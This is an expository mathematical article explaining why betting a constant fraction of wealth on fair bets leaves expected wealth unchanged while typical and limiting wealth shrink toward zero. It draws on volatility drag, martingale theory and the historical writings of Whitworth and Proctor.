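# Why betting a constant fraction of wealth loses money over time, even on fair bets

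## What does it mean to bet a constant fraction, and to lose by it?

Constant-proportion betting means staking the same fraction of one's current wealth on every bet. Someone with 100 who stakes 20% bets 20. If the bet wins and wealth rises to 120, the next stake is 24; if it loses and wealth drops to 80, the next stake is 16. Because the stake shrinks along with the bettor's wealth, the bettor never goes into debt and never loses everything in one round. On fair bets, which favour neither side, the bettor's expected wealth never changes, but actual wealth tends to zero with probability one. Both results can be proved, and neither depends on a fee, house advantage or biased coin.

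### Fair bets and fixed fractions

A bet is fair when its expected gain is zero. The expected gain is the average of the possible gains, each weighted by its probability. *Expected values*, a teaching page from the philosophy department of the University of Hong Kong, describes a bet on two coins in which the player wins $2 if both show heads and loses $1 otherwise. The expected gain is 2 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4, or −$0.25, so the bet is unfair to the player. If the prize were $3, the expected gain would be zero and the bet would be fair, even though the player would still lose three times out of four.

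Let X be the gain on a stake of 1. In the repaired two-coin bet X is 3 or −1, and for a coin toss at even odds it is 1 or −1. The expected value of X is the bettor's edge, and a bet is fair if its edge is zero. In a sequence of bets, each one must be fair at the moment it is made. *Fair Games*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Bath, therefore requires the average payout, given everything that has happened so far, to equal the stake. When coin tosses are independent, any bet with zero edge meets this requirement, because earlier tosses don't affect the next one.

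Now let f be the stake fraction, the share of current wealth at risk in one round. A round with gain X changes wealth by f·X times its current level, which is to say it multiplies wealth by 1 + f·X. Starting from W₀, wealth after n rounds is

Wₙ = W₀ × (1 + f·X₁) × (1 + f·X₂) × … × (1 + f·Xₙ)

Nakata (2024), in *Large deviations and fairness for a betting game*, studies the game in this form, with the added condition that every factor is positive, so that the bettor always has something left to bet. The same product gives the value of a fund that reinvests all its capital in every period, and is also used in statistics. Wang, Agrawal and Ramdas (2026), in *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies*, consider a statistician who bets against a hypothesis and counts growth in the betting wealth as evidence against it. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, and the wealth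 of a statistician who keeps staking the same fraction dwindles to nothing.

### Two tosses of a coin

Most of what is strange here already shows after two rounds. Take a fair coin at even odds, a starting wealth of 100 and a stake of 20% of current wealth. Heads multiplies wealth by 1.2 and tails multiplies it by 0.8. There are four possible histories, all equally likely. (The two right-hand columns record each history's returns in two different ways, which the next few paragraphs explain.)

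| Tosses | After round 1 | After round 2 | Sum of simple returns | Sum of log returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 120 | 144 | +0.40 | +0.365 |
| heads, tails | 120 | 96 | 0 | −0.041 |
| tails, heads | 80 | 96 | 0 | −0.041 |
| tails, tails | 80 | 64 | −0.40 | −0.446 |

The mean of 144, 96, 96 and 64 is 100, the starting wealth, but three of the four results are below 100. The gain of 44 in one history equals the combined losses of 4, 4 and 36 in the other three.

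The two middle histories each have one win and one loss, and both leave the bettor with 96, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 in either order. If the win comes first, the loss applies to 120 and takes away 24, more than the 20 just won. If the loss comes first, the win applies to only 80 and brings back 16 of the 20 lost. Larger swings lose more. In an example from *Asset Return Calculations*, a chapter section of an online finance textbook, a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise turns $1 into $0.75, and recovering the full dollar would have taken a 100% rise.

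The median is the middle outcome when all possible histories are ranked by final wealth. After two rounds it is 96, already below the mean of 100. After four rounds there are sixteen possible histories. The mean is still 100, but the median has fallen to 92.16, and eleven of the sixteen histories end in a loss.

A flat stake of 20 in every round would have given 140, 100, 100 and 60 instead, because each win or loss changes wealth by the same amount, whatever its level. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, call this kind of repetition additive. Betting a constant fraction exposes the bettor to multiplicative noise, which means random shocks proportional to current wealth. Under such noise, a win and a loss of the same percentage do not cancel.

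### From products to sums

There are two common ways to record the result of a round. The simple return is the change in value divided by the starting value, so it is +0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails. The log return is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the end value to the starting value, which is ln 1.2, about +0.182, for heads and ln 0.8, about −0.223, for tails. The two are nearly equal for small changes, but the log return is always lower unless the value hasn't changed.

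The table shows why the logarithm is useful. After one head and one tail, the simple returns add up to zero, but wealth has fallen by 4%. The sum of simple returns doesn't give the overall change in wealth when the stake keeps changing. The log returns add up to −0.041, which is the logarithm of 0.96, the ratio of final to initial wealth. Log returns add across rounds because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

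The same difference appears between the arithmetic and geometric means of the growth factors 1.2 and 0.8. The arithmetic mean is 1, which suggests that the bettor breaks even. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, √0.96, or about 0.980. Applying this factor twice would take the bettor from 100 to 96. Averaging the log returns gives the same result, since half of −0.041 is about −0.020, the logarithm of 0.980. Hudson and Gregoriou, in *Calculating and comparing security returns is harder than you think*, find that the mean log return of a set of investment returns is also lower than the mean simple return, by an amount related to the variance, a measure of how widely the returns are spread.

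A bettor might hope that things even out over more than two rounds. By the law of large numbers, the average of independent draws from the same distribution approaches the expected value as the number of draws grows. For a fair coin, the share of heads tends to one half. The strong form of the law holds almost surely, meaning with probability one. Exceptions such as an endless run of heads are conceivable, but all of them together have probability zero.

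This is a law about averages, and so about sums. Wealth under constant-proportion betting is a product, and the law has no direct grip on it. Taking logarithms of the product formula fixes that:

ln(Wₙ / W₀) = ln(1 + f·X₁) + ln(1 + f·X₂) + … + ln(1 + f·Xₙ)

Each term on the right is the log return of one round. Denain and Steinhardt, in *Kelly Betting*, a university lecture on choosing stake sizes, take the logarithm because mathematicians know more about the long-run behaviour of sums than of products. If the rounds are independent and identically distributed, the terms are too. Dividing both sides by n then gives a single bettor's average log return, which by the law of large numbers tends, almost surely, to the expected log return per round. This expected value is the growth rate. In the running example it is half of ln 1.2 plus half of ln 0.8, or about −0.020.

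*Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) describes the logarithm of wealth as a random walk, a path built from independent random steps, with the growth rate as its drift. With the fair coin and a 20% stake, steps up of 0.182 and steps down of 0.223 are equally likely, so the logarithm of wealth drifts downward.

*Expected values* explains the expected gain of a bet as the average of wins and losses if one bets over and over, and most people probably think of it in a similar way. This is correct for X, the gain per unit staked. By the law of large numbers, the average of X tends to zero over a long run of fair tosses, even for the constant-proportion bettor. The same reasoning is easy to apply to this bettor's wealth, but it fails there because the stakes change with wealth, so the X's are not equally weighted. If heads and tails come out even, the bettor ends up poorer. By Nakata's formula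 for the break-even share of wins, a bettor who stakes 20% at even odds needs heads in slightly more than 55% of the tosses to stay level.

### What "losing" can mean

The claim that this betting rule loses money on fair bets could mean at least three things, and not all of them are true.

Expected wealth stays constant when the bets are fair, so "losing" here must mean something other than a fall in expected wealth. The factor 1 + f·X has an expected value of exactly 1, so a bettor's expected wealth at the end of a round equals their wealth at the start. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale, which is different from the doubling system of the same name. In the example, expected wealth is 100 after two rounds and 100 after two million. One way to picture this expectation is as the average wealth of an enormous crowd of bettors who each start with 100, stake 20% every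 round and toss their own coin.

Losing money could also mean that median wealth falls, and it does. The median is 96 after two rounds, 92.16 after four, and about 13 after a hundred. Denain and Steinhardt treat the median as the typical outcome, which is reasonable in the coin example, where the median history has as many heads as tails. Some people are still ahead after a hundred rounds, but this takes at least 56 heads, which happens about 14% of the time.

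The median, though, describes the whole crowd at a fixed date. It doesn't rule out that one bettor who keeps playing is ahead at round 100, behind at round 200 and ahead again at round 300. In the strongest sense, losing means that a single bettor's wealth tends to zero almost surely as play continues forever, and this is also true. For any level, however low, such as 1 or 0.01, there is with probability one a round after which the bettor's wealth stays below that level. The timing of that round depends on luck, and for some bettors it comes very late.

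Wealth never reaches zero, since every factor in the product is positive. Even a hundred tails in a row would leave a tiny positive sum. Wang and colleagues say that the bettor goes bankrupt, but they mean that wealth approaches zero in the limit. In *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, ruin means a wealth of exactly zero, which cannot happen to a bettor who always holds something back.

Nakata proves that for any fair bet with a finite number of outcomes, the probability of being ahead of the starting wealth after n rounds tends to zero as n grows. This holds for every f strictly between 0 and 1 that keeps every factor positive. That result alone would still allow a bettor's wealth to hover just below its starting value forever. For the fair coin, Nakata also proves the stronger result that wealth itself tends to zero almost surely.

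Every bet is fair, so expected wealth is 100 at every round, yet wealth tends to 0 in almost every possible history. Nakata remarks that this result seems paradoxical, and traces the conflict to the order of two operations, averaging and taking the limit. Averaging over all histories at round n and then letting n grow gives 100, while letting each history run forever and then averaging gives 0.

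## Why does a fair bet shrink the bankroll?

Suppose someone stakes a fraction f of their bankroll, the whole fund they have to bet with, at even odds, and then does it again. One bet wins and the other loses. The win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and the loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the two together leave

(1 + f) × (1 − f) = 1 − f²

of what was there before, in either order. The +f of the win cancels the −f of the loss, but nothing cancels the −f². With a stake of 20%, f² is 0.04, the 4% that one head and one tail cost in the running example.

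Whitworth had included this arithmetic in an English textbook, *Choice and Chance*, by 1870. He considered a man who always stakes 1/n of his fund. One win and one loss, in either order, cost the man 1/n² of it. If he starts with £100 and stakes a tenth each time, one win and one loss leave him with £99, and ten of each leave him with about £90.

### How fast the money goes

With a fair coin, the log return of a round is ln(1 + f) or ln(1 − f) with equal probability. The growth rate is therefore

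½ ln(1 + f) + ½ ln(1 − f) = ½ ln(1 − f²)

This is negative for every stake f between 0 and 1, because 1 − f² is then less than 1. It also gives the median, since the middle history has as many heads as tails, so median wealth is multiplied by 1 − f² every two rounds. Lozada (2024), in *Passive Investing Beats Active Because Volatility Drags Down Terminal Wealth’s Median*, proves that for repeated coin flips with any two positive growth factors, median wealth compounds at their geometric mean and mean wealth compounds at their arithmetic mean, which is 1 for a fair bet.

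To find how long median wealth takes to halve, divide ln 2 (about 0.693) by the size of the growth rate.

| Stake fraction | Lost in one win and one loss | Growth rate per round | Rounds to halve median wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | −0.00005 | about 13,863 |
| 5% | 0.25% | −0.00125 | about 554 |
| 10% | 1% | −0.00503 | about 138 |
| 20% | 4% | −0.0204 | about 34 |
| 50% | 25% | −0.1438 | about 5 |

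At one toss a minute, eight hours a day, the median time to lose half the bankroll is about 29 days for the cautious bettor in the top row and five minutes for the bettor in the bottom row. Doubling a small stake roughly quadruples the loss per round, because the loss is roughly proportional to f².

A round costs roughly f²/2 of the bankroll, which is about f/2 of the amount staked, or 10% of the stake for someone who bets 20% of the bankroll. This explains the break-even share of heads in Nakata's formula. Winning 55% of the tosses gives an average gain of 10% of the stake, which just about offsets the loss.

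Whitworth argues that a bettor can't expect to win more often than he loses, so if he goes on indefinitely he must expect to lose money. This argument is incomplete because an exact tie becomes less likely as the tosses go on, and some players will have won more often than they lost. However, to stay level over n tosses, a bettor needs about nf/4 more heads than an even split would give, while the number of heads typically differs from an even split by about √n/2. The required surplus grows in proportion to n and the typical difference only in proportion to √n, so good luck can offset the loss for a while but then falls increasingly short.

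The two are equal when n is about 4/f². That is 100 tosses for a stake of 20%, but 40,000 for a stake of 1%. Someone who bets 1% of their bankroll at a time could play for a long while without noticing that it tends to shrink.

### Any bet with an average of zero

The argument so far depends little on the coin. The general result follows because the logarithm is concave, meaning that each additional unit of wealth raises it by less than the one before.

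A bettor who has 100 and stakes 20 ends up with either 120 or 80. The logarithm of the bettor's wealth starts at 4.605 and becomes 4.787 after a win or 4.382 after a loss. The average of these two values is 4.585, which is below the starting value. On the graph, this average is the height of the midpoint of the straight line joining the points for 80 and 120, and the curve passes above that line. Jensen's inequality generalizes this to any concave function, for which the average of the function's values is at most its value at the average. For the logarithm, it is strictly less whenever the outcomes vary.

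For a fair bet there is a proof in two lines. The straight line y touches the curve ln(1 + y) at y = 0 and lies above it everywhere else, so

ln(1 + y) ≤ y, with equality only at y = 0

If we substitute f·X, the simple return of one round, for y and average over the outcomes, the right-hand side becomes f times the expected value of X, which is zero because the bet is fair. The left-hand side becomes the growth rate, which must be negative unless X is always zero.

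A fair bet can shrink the bankroll even when the odds are uneven and the gains and losses differ in size. The repaired two-coin bet from the previous section, which wins 3 with probability 1/4 and loses 1 otherwise, has a growth rate of −0.0499 at a stake of 20%. If the rounds are independent and identically distributed and 1 + f·X is always positive, a negative growth rate means that wealth tends to zero almost surely, by the law of large numbers. If some outcome takes the whole bankroll, wealth reaches zero the first time that outcome occurs.

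### Half the variance

Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the loss and not its size. For that one can expand the logarithm as a series:

ln(1 + y) = y − y²/2 + y³/3 − y⁴/4 + …

Putting in f·X again and averaging term by term gives

growth rate = −f²σ²/2 + f³E[X³]/3 − f⁴E[X⁴]/4 + …

Here E[ ] is the expected value and σ² is the variance of X. For a fair bet, X averages zero, so the term in X drops out and σ² equals the average of X². The leading term that remains is minus half of f²σ², the variance of the simple return.

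Volatility drag is the amount by which the growth rate falls below the logarithm of the average growth factor. For a fair bet, the average growth factor is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so volatility drag accounts for all of the negative growth rate. Lozada lists other names for the effect, including variance drain and volatility tax.

For the coin, X² and X⁴ are always 1 and the average of X³ is zero. With a stake of 20%, the first term is −0.02 and the next nonzero term is −0.0004. Their sum, −0.0204, matches the exact rate to three significant figures. The first term alone differs from the exact rate by about 0.5% at a stake of 10%, 2% at 20% and 13% at 50%. So half the variance is a good enough estimate of the loss rate when no single round can change the bankroll by much.

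A small stake doesn't guarantee that condition, which concerns the largest possible change in the bankroll. For example, a bet that pays 99 to 1 and wins with probability 1/100 is fair and has a variance of 99 per unit staked. At a stake of 20%, half the variance of the simple return is 1.98, so the approximation gives a growth rate of −1.98, while the exact rate is −0.19. The approximation is wrong by a factor of ten because a win multiplies the bankroll by almost 21, and the series doesn't converge for changes of that size. At a stake of 0.1%, a win adds about a tenth to the bankroll, and the approximation is within 7% of the exact rate.

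Investors also often misuse the rule by subtracting half the variance from the average growth factor and treating the result as the compound return they should expect. Lozada discusses a paper by de La Grandville written mainly to show that this is a poor approximation. One reason is that the drag on the *expected* compound return builds up with the number of periods, whereas the growth rate is the same in every round. In Lozada's formula for lognormal returns (returns whose logarithm follows the bell curve), a fair investment with a variance of 0.04 has an expected compound growth factor of 1 over one period, 0.990 over two and 0.983 over ten. It approaches 0.981 only over a very long horizon.

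The term with E[X³] depends on skew, the lopsidedness of the gains and losses. To see how much it matters, compare two fair bets, both with variance 2, at a stake of 20%:

| Bet | Half the variance | Exact growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Win 2 with probability 1/3, otherwise lose 1 | −0.04 | −0.0366 |
| Win 1 with probability 2/3, otherwise lose 2 | −0.04 | −0.0487 |

(A loss of 2 means losing twice the nominal stake, as happens to someone who collects a small premium for covering a larger risk. With f at 20%, that takes 40% of the bankroll.)

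The bettor who wins two rounds out of three loses money faster than the one who wins one out of three. The first bettor's wealth halves in about 14 rounds and the second's in about 19. The skew term is −0.0053 for the first bettor, who occasionally has a large loss, and +0.0053 for the second, who occasionally has a large win. Skew matters because the logarithm falls more and more steeply as wealth approaches zero, so one big loss does more harm than two small ones with the same total.

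However, a positive skew never makes the growth rate of a fair bet positive, because of Jensen's inequality. The fourth term also lowers the growth rate, since X⁴ can't be negative, and it is largest for bets with rare and extreme outcomes.

### From rounds to continuous time

Betting smaller amounts more often barely reduces the loss if the total variance stays the same. One round at a stake of 20%, four at 10%, sixteen at 5% and four hundred at 1% all have a total variance of 0.04. Their total expected log returns are −0.02041, −0.02010, −0.02003 and −0.02000, respectively. As the stakes get smaller, the corrections shrink and the total approaches minus half the variance.

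Carried to the limit, this gives geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of share prices, in which a tiny random shock proportional to current wealth arrives at every instant. With zero drift, which is the continuous counterpart of a fair bet, its equation is

dW = s·W·dB

W is wealth and s is the volatility, 0.2 in this example. B is Brownian motion, a random path whose change dB over a short time dt follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance dt. Since dB has mean zero, the expected change in wealth is zero at every moment.

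Ordinary calculus would suggest that the logarithm of wealth changes by dW/W, or s·dB, and so has no drift either. Itô's formula, the version of the chain rule for random paths like this one, corrects that. The correction comes from the same series as before:

change in ln W = dW/W − ½(dW/W)² + ⅓(dW/W)³ − …

The first term, s·dB, averages zero. The second, −½s²(dB)², has to stay, although in ordinary calculus we would drop it as the square of something tiny. If we divide one unit of time into 10,000 steps of length 0.0001, a smooth path changes by around 0.0001 in each step. The square of that change is around 0.00000001, so all 10,000 squares add up to only about 0.0001. Brownian motion is much rougher. Its change in each step has variance 0.0001 and so a typical size of 0.01. The square of that change is around 0.0001, and 10,000 such squares add up to about 1, the length of time that has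 passed.

As the steps get shorter, the random variation in this sum averages out and (dB)² can be replaced by dt. The cubes go the other way. Each has a typical size of 0.000001, so even if they all had the same sign they would add up to only about 0.01, and this shrinks toward zero with the step length. That leaves

d(ln W) = s·dB − (s²/2)·dt

So −s²/2 is the drift of the logarithm, and it enters through the second term of the series, the one that measures how sharply the logarithm bends. Skew has disappeared from the result because all the higher terms vanish. (Itô's formula belongs with a convention in which each shock acts on the wealth held just before it, as a bet does; under the rival convention of Stratonovich the same equation means something else.)

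Adding up the changes from time 0 to time t gives the solution:

W at time t = W₀ × exp(s·B − s²t/2)

The median of B is zero, so median wealth is W₀ × exp(−s²t/2). After 100 units of time it has fallen from 100 to 13.5, close to the coin-tossing bettor's 13 after 100 rounds. Mean wealth stays at W₀ because the average of exp(s·B) is exp(+s²t/2), which exactly offsets the factor exp(−s²t/2). But the typical size of B grows only like the square root of t, so in the long run −s²t/2 outweighs s·B and wealth tends to zero.

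### Does volatility cause anything?

Some investment writers dislike the idea of volatility drag. *The Myth of Volatility Drag (Part 2)* (2018), a post on the CFA Institute blog Enterprising Investor, argues that the supposed drag is only the gap between the arithmetic mean and the smaller geometric mean, not a force acting on returns. In its example, a $100 investment falls by 10%, then rises by 10%, and ends at $99. People blame volatility for the lost dollar because they take the average return to be zero. But according to the post, zero is the wrong average, because the two percentages apply to different amounts and the returns multiply. One could just as well speak of "volatility inflation", it argues, since volatility raises the arithmetic mean.

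The post illustrates this with four funds that all grow at a compound rate of 5% a year for ten years. Three have higher variance than the fourth, yet all four end at the same value, so volatility doesn't seem to have hurt investors. A reader, William Gilmore, adds the example of a bond bought at half its face value and held for 20 years until it pays out in full. It returns 3.53% a year however much its price swings in between.

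The examples are right, but they fix the end value in advance. If a steady fund returns 5% every year and a volatile one alternates between +26% and −12.5%, both are up 10.25% after two years. The volatile fund's average simple return is 6.75%, which is 1.75 points higher than the steady fund's. When the end value is fixed, more volatility requires a higher arithmetic mean, and "inflation" is a fair description.

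A fair bet has an expected simple return of zero whatever the stake, but the final bankroll can still depend on the stake. Suppose three people start with 100 each and watch the same hundred tosses, fifty of which come up heads. One stakes nothing and still has 100. Another stakes 10% of their current bankroll on each toss and ends with 60.5, and the third stakes 20% and ends with 13. Only their stakes differed, so in any everyday sense of the word, the larger stake caused the larger loss.

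Boris Müller, another reader, gives a similar answer in a comment on Enterprising Investor's post. Investors can reduce volatility by diversifying across assets that don't all move together. If the arithmetic mean stays the same, their compound growth goes up. Müller adds that compound growth is what investors care about, but this is disputed.

Part of the objection is correct. Volatility doesn't reduce wealth beyond what the wins and losses themselves do. A growth rate calculated from actual starting and final values already includes the drag, so subtracting it again would count it twice. Lower volatility doesn't necessarily raise growth either, because a change that makes returns steadier may also reduce their mean. Lozada also points out that there is no drag on expected wealth.

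### Fair wagers in Whitworth and Proctor

Whitworth's appendix "On the Disadvantage of Gambling" argues that a fair wager harms both people who make it. The proof depends on what it means to repeat a bet, which Whitworth saw could mean two things. If a boy with a shilling (twelve pence) bets sixpence on a coin toss and wins, he has eighteen pence. He could then repeat the bet by staking sixpence again, or by again staking half of what he has, which is now ninepence.

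A player who keeps staking the same sum is almost certain to be ruined eventually, because his funds are limited and those of the world he plays against are practically unlimited. His balance wanders up and down, and he has to stop once it reaches zero. His ruin comes from that stopping point, not from the f² in the earlier calculation. A player who always stakes the same fraction, 1/n of his fund, never has to stop, so for this case Whitworth needs the other argument, that a win and a loss together reduce the fund by 1/n² of its value.

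Whitworth also used that argument to calculate the price at which someone who repeats a gamble in proportion to their funds ends up neither richer nor poorer once each result has occurred its average number of times. In modern terms, this is the price at which the growth rate is zero. In one example, a lottery has 99 blanks and one prize of £100, so a fair ticket costs £1, or twenty shillings. A man who owns £1 can afford to pay about one shilling for a ticket. With £10 he can pay nearly five shillings, with £100 nearly fourteen, and with £1,000 nineteen.

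For someone whose fund is large compared with the prizes, Whitworth's formula reduces to the expected prize minus its variance divided by twice the fund. As a share of the fund, the deduction is half the variance of the simple return, which is the volatility drag. Whitworth remarks that his result is substantially the same as one Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738. Bernoulli started from an assumption about what money is worth to its owner, while Whitworth asked what happens when the bet is repeated. Whitworth was clear that his new price didn't replace the mathematical expectation.

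The same reasoning explains insurance. If one ship in twenty is lost, the owner of a ship and cargo worth £20,000 has an expectation of £19,000, and the fair premium is £1,000. By Whitworth's argument, the owner is better off insuring even at a somewhat higher premium, and the insurer, who covers many such risks, can profit from the difference.

The weakest step in Whitworth's argument is the one from the long run to a single bet. He argues that if a short course of play were worthwhile and left the player richer, continuing would be even more worthwhile, so play that is ruinous in the long run can't be sensible in the short run. This assumes that a player has no good reason to stop after a set number of bets, but someone who wants to toss a coin once and go home doesn't have to keep tossing it.

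In *Chance and Luck* (1887), the astronomer and popular writer Richard Proctor argues that "in the long run even fair wagering and gambling must lead to loss". His main example is a player who doubles the stake after every loss, which is very different from staking a constant fraction. Suppose the player has a little over £1,000 and first stakes £1. Each venture earns £1 unless the player loses ten tosses in a row, which costs £1,023. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, so the venture is exactly fair. Proctor says that a player who persists is practically certain to be ruined, even if the bank takes no percentage.

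This ruin comes from running out of money, as Whitworth's boy would if he kept staking sixpence, so it isn't evidence that staking a constant fraction loses money. But Proctor noticed something that matters for both kinds of loss. On fair terms, the bank doesn't grow rich even though nearly every customer is ruined. Some of the few players who escape ruin have extraordinary runs of luck, and in the long run their enormous winnings cancel what the bank has taken from everyone else.

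## If average wealth never falls, where does the money go?

When people stake a constant fraction of their wealth, the gains of a few lucky players balance everyone else's losses. In the running example, about 2.8% of bettors hold more than half of all expected wealth after 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, about 0.07% hold practically all of it. Expected wealth stays constant because the lucky players' fortunes grow as fast as their share of the population shrinks.

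### Expected wealth stays at 100

A fair toss doesn't change expected wealth, which is still 100 after any finite number of rounds. But wealth can be distributed in many ways with the same average. A thousand people could have 100 each, or one could have 100,000 and the other 999 nothing.

### Why wealth tends to zero all the same

By the law of large numbers, a bettor's average log return almost surely tends to the growth rate, about −0.0204. Pick any number between that and zero, such as −0.01. In almost every history there is a round after which the average log return stays below −0.01, and from then on

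Wₙ < 100 × e^(−0.01n)

The right-hand side is already down to 0.0045 at n = 1,000, and it tends to zero, so wealth does too.

Nakata proves the result for the fair coin without using the growth rate. The proof relies on wealth being a martingale that can't fall below zero. By a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob, any such process almost surely converges to a finite limit. To see why, suppose wealth kept swinging between 50 and 60. An onlooker could buy the bankroll whenever it was worth 50 or less and sell it whenever it was worth 60 or more, making at least 10 each time. The onlooker could lose at most 50, on a last purchase that never recovered. But owning a bankroll that someone stakes on fair bets is itself a fair bet, so the onlooker's expected profit is zero. There can then be at most five profitable sales on average, so endless swings have probability zero. The same reasoning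 applies to any other two levels.

Wealth therefore has a limit, and Nakata uses a theorem of Kakutani to identify it. The theorem concerns products of independent, non-negative factors that each have a mean of 1, as the growth factors of a fair bet do. It turns on the average square root of each factor. For the coin this is

½√1.2 + ½√0.8 ≈ 0.99494

The square root of the bettor's wealth starts at 10, and its expected value shrinks by about 0.5% a round, to 6.0 after 100 rounds and 0.06 after 1,000. This expected value couldn't tend to zero if wealth had any chance of settling above zero, so wealth tends to zero almost surely.

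Taking square roots works here because it reduces the influence of huge fortunes. Someone with 1,000,000 counts 10,000 times as much as someone with 100 in an average of wealth, but only 100 times as much in an average of square roots.

In its general form, Kakutani's theorem adds up, over all rounds, the amounts by which these average square roots fall short of 1. If the sum is infinite, the product tends to zero. If it is finite, the limit has the same expected value as the start. With a constant stake every round adds the same 0.00506, so the sum is infinite. (Stakes that shrink fast enough can keep it finite.)

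In the coin example, every toss changes wealth by a fifth. A bankroll near 50 would keep jumping by about 10 each round, so it could not settle there, and the same is true of any other level above zero. Since we already know that wealth settles down, it must settle at zero.

### Who holds the average after 100 rounds

Any particular sequence of 100 tosses has probability (½)¹⁰⁰. If it contains k heads, the bettor ends with 100 × 1.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. The sequence contributes its probability times that final wealth to the expected value. Since ½ × 1.2 = 0.6 and ½ × 0.8 = 0.4, the contribution is

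100 × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Apart from the factor of 100, this is the probability of the same sequence for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The share of expected wealth that comes from any group of sequences is therefore the probability of that group with the 60% coin. For a bettor who stakes a fraction f of wealth at even odds, the corresponding coin lands heads with probability (1 + f)/2.

In a very large crowd of bettors who have each tossed a coin 100 times, the average number of heads per bettor is 50. But if we pick a unit of money at random, its owner will have tossed 60 heads on average, because people with more heads own more of the money.

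| Heads in 100 tosses | Final wealth | Share of bettors | Share of expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | below 9 | 46.0% | 1.7% |
| 50 to 55 | 13 to 99 | 40.4% | 16.2% |
| 56 to 59 | 148 to 499 | 10.7% | 27.8% |
| 60 to 64 | 749 to 3,791 | 2.7% | 36.4% |
| 65 or more | 5,687 and up | 0.2% | 17.9% |

The last two rows cover 2.8% of bettors, who hold 54% of the expected wealth, an average of about 1,900 each. The 14% who finish ahead hold 82% of it, while median wealth is 13. Replacing a tail with a head multiplies final wealth by 1.2/0.8, or 1.5, so the possible outcomes jump from 99 to 148 and nobody ends with exactly 100.

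The most extreme outcomes add practically nothing to the average. A hundred heads in a row would turn 100 into about 8.3 billion, but the chance of this is less than one in 10³⁰. After 100 rounds, the average depends mostly on people with around 60 heads, who are uncommon but easy to find in a crowd of a thousand.

As the rounds go on, the share of heads clusters around 50% among bettors, but around 60% when bettors are weighted by their money. The two distributions still overlap a good deal after 100 rounds but hardly at all after 1,000. By then a bettor needs at least 551 heads to be ahead, and about 0.07% of bettors have that many. A 60% coin would give at least 551 heads about 99.9% of the time, so this 0.07% of bettors holds about 99.9% of the expected wealth.

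### Why the limit and the average can't change places

Expected wealth is 100 at every round, but wealth itself tends to 0. Nakata explains that this can happen because the wealth sequence doesn't satisfy a condition called uniform integrability.

A sequence of random amounts is uniformly integrable if, for any tolerance, say 1% of the starting wealth, there is a single cutoff above which values contribute less than that tolerance to the average in every round. If such a sequence also converges almost surely, the average of its limit equals the limit of its averages.

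Constant-proportion betting fails the test. Bettors above a cutoff of 1,000 hold 46% of the expected wealth after 100 rounds and more than 99% after 1,000 rounds, though by then fewer than one bettor in 5,000 is that rich. A higher cutoff only delays this, because the wealth of someone staking 20% on a 60% coin grows without limit and eventually passes any level. The expected wealth therefore moves above every cutoff, into less and less probable histories. In the limit each bettor has nothing, so no history accounts for the expected wealth of 100.

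### How many bettors it takes to see an average of 100

The expected value is an average over all possible histories, but any real group of bettors experiences only some of them. In *Dynamical Optimization Theory of a Diversified Portfolio*, Marsili, Maslov and Zhang model stock prices as products of random factors. They point out that the expected value of such a product comes mainly from exponentially unlikely outcomes, so any finite number of trials is very unlikely to reproduce it.

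In a crowd of 1,000 bettors, about 28 have 60 heads or more after 100 rounds, and the crowd's mean wealth is typically within 20 or so of 100. After 1,000 rounds, half the expected wealth comes from outcomes with 600 heads or more. A bettor has about a one in seven billion chance of getting that many, so if everyone on Earth played, roughly one person would. The luckiest of the 1,000 bettors will probably have about 551 heads and a fortune of 131, and the crowd's mean wealth will most likely be below 1.

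Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, a page that accompanies a simulation, explains that the most probable histories dominate when there are few trials. As the number of trials increases, rare histories begin to turn up and the observed average fluctuates greatly. The average converges to the true value only once the sample contains enough rare histories.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, calculate how large a sample has to be. Importance sampling is a way of estimating an average for one probability distribution from a sample of another, by giving each observation a weight. Here the sample comes from the fair coin and the target is the 60% coin. The weight of each history is the bettor's final wealth divided by 100, so the average weight in the sample is the crowd's mean wealth divided by 100. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove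 that the sample needs roughly e^L members, where L is the expected logarithm of the weight under the target distribution. (Statisticians call L the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.) For the running example,

L = n × (0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8) ≈ 0.0201n

That comes to about 7 bettors for 100 rounds, 24,000 for 500 and 560 million for 1,000. These figures are rough, because the theorem allows an error factor that grows exponentially with the square root of n. For 1,000 rounds, that factor is several hundred in either direction. The estimate is still much sharper than the usual one, which is based on the variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that for coin tosses the variance method can greatly overestimate the number of observations needed. Here it would give about 1.04ⁿ bettors, or 10¹⁷ for 1,000 rounds.

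The formula also gives how long a crowd of a given size can keep up with its expected wealth. A crowd ten times as large keeps up for only about 114 more rounds. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, find a similar pattern in continuous time. They simulated groups of up to 1,024 investments. Each investment had an expected growth of 5% per unit of time, but was so volatile that in the long run it shrank by about 5% per unit of time. The average of a large group at first followed the expected value upward, then fell away from it. Each doubling of the group delayed the average's fall below its starting value by about the same length of time.

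The average wealth of any finite group of bettors tends to zero. For a million bettors, the average is their total wealth divided by a million, so if each bettor's wealth tends to zero, the average does too. The average would stay at 100 forever only if there were infinitely many bettors.

### The other side of the bets

When a bettor loses 20, whoever took the other side of the bet gains 20. If a single bank takes all of one bettor's bets, its profit after n rounds is 100 minus the bettor's remaining wealth. The bank's expected profit is therefore zero after every round, but its actual profit almost surely tends to 100, the bettor's entire starting wealth.

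To make money from fair bets this way, the bank must be able to pay whatever the bettor wins in the meantime, and those winnings have no upper limit. Like Proctor's player who doubles the stake after every loss, the bank is very likely to make a modest profit but has a small chance of an enormous loss.

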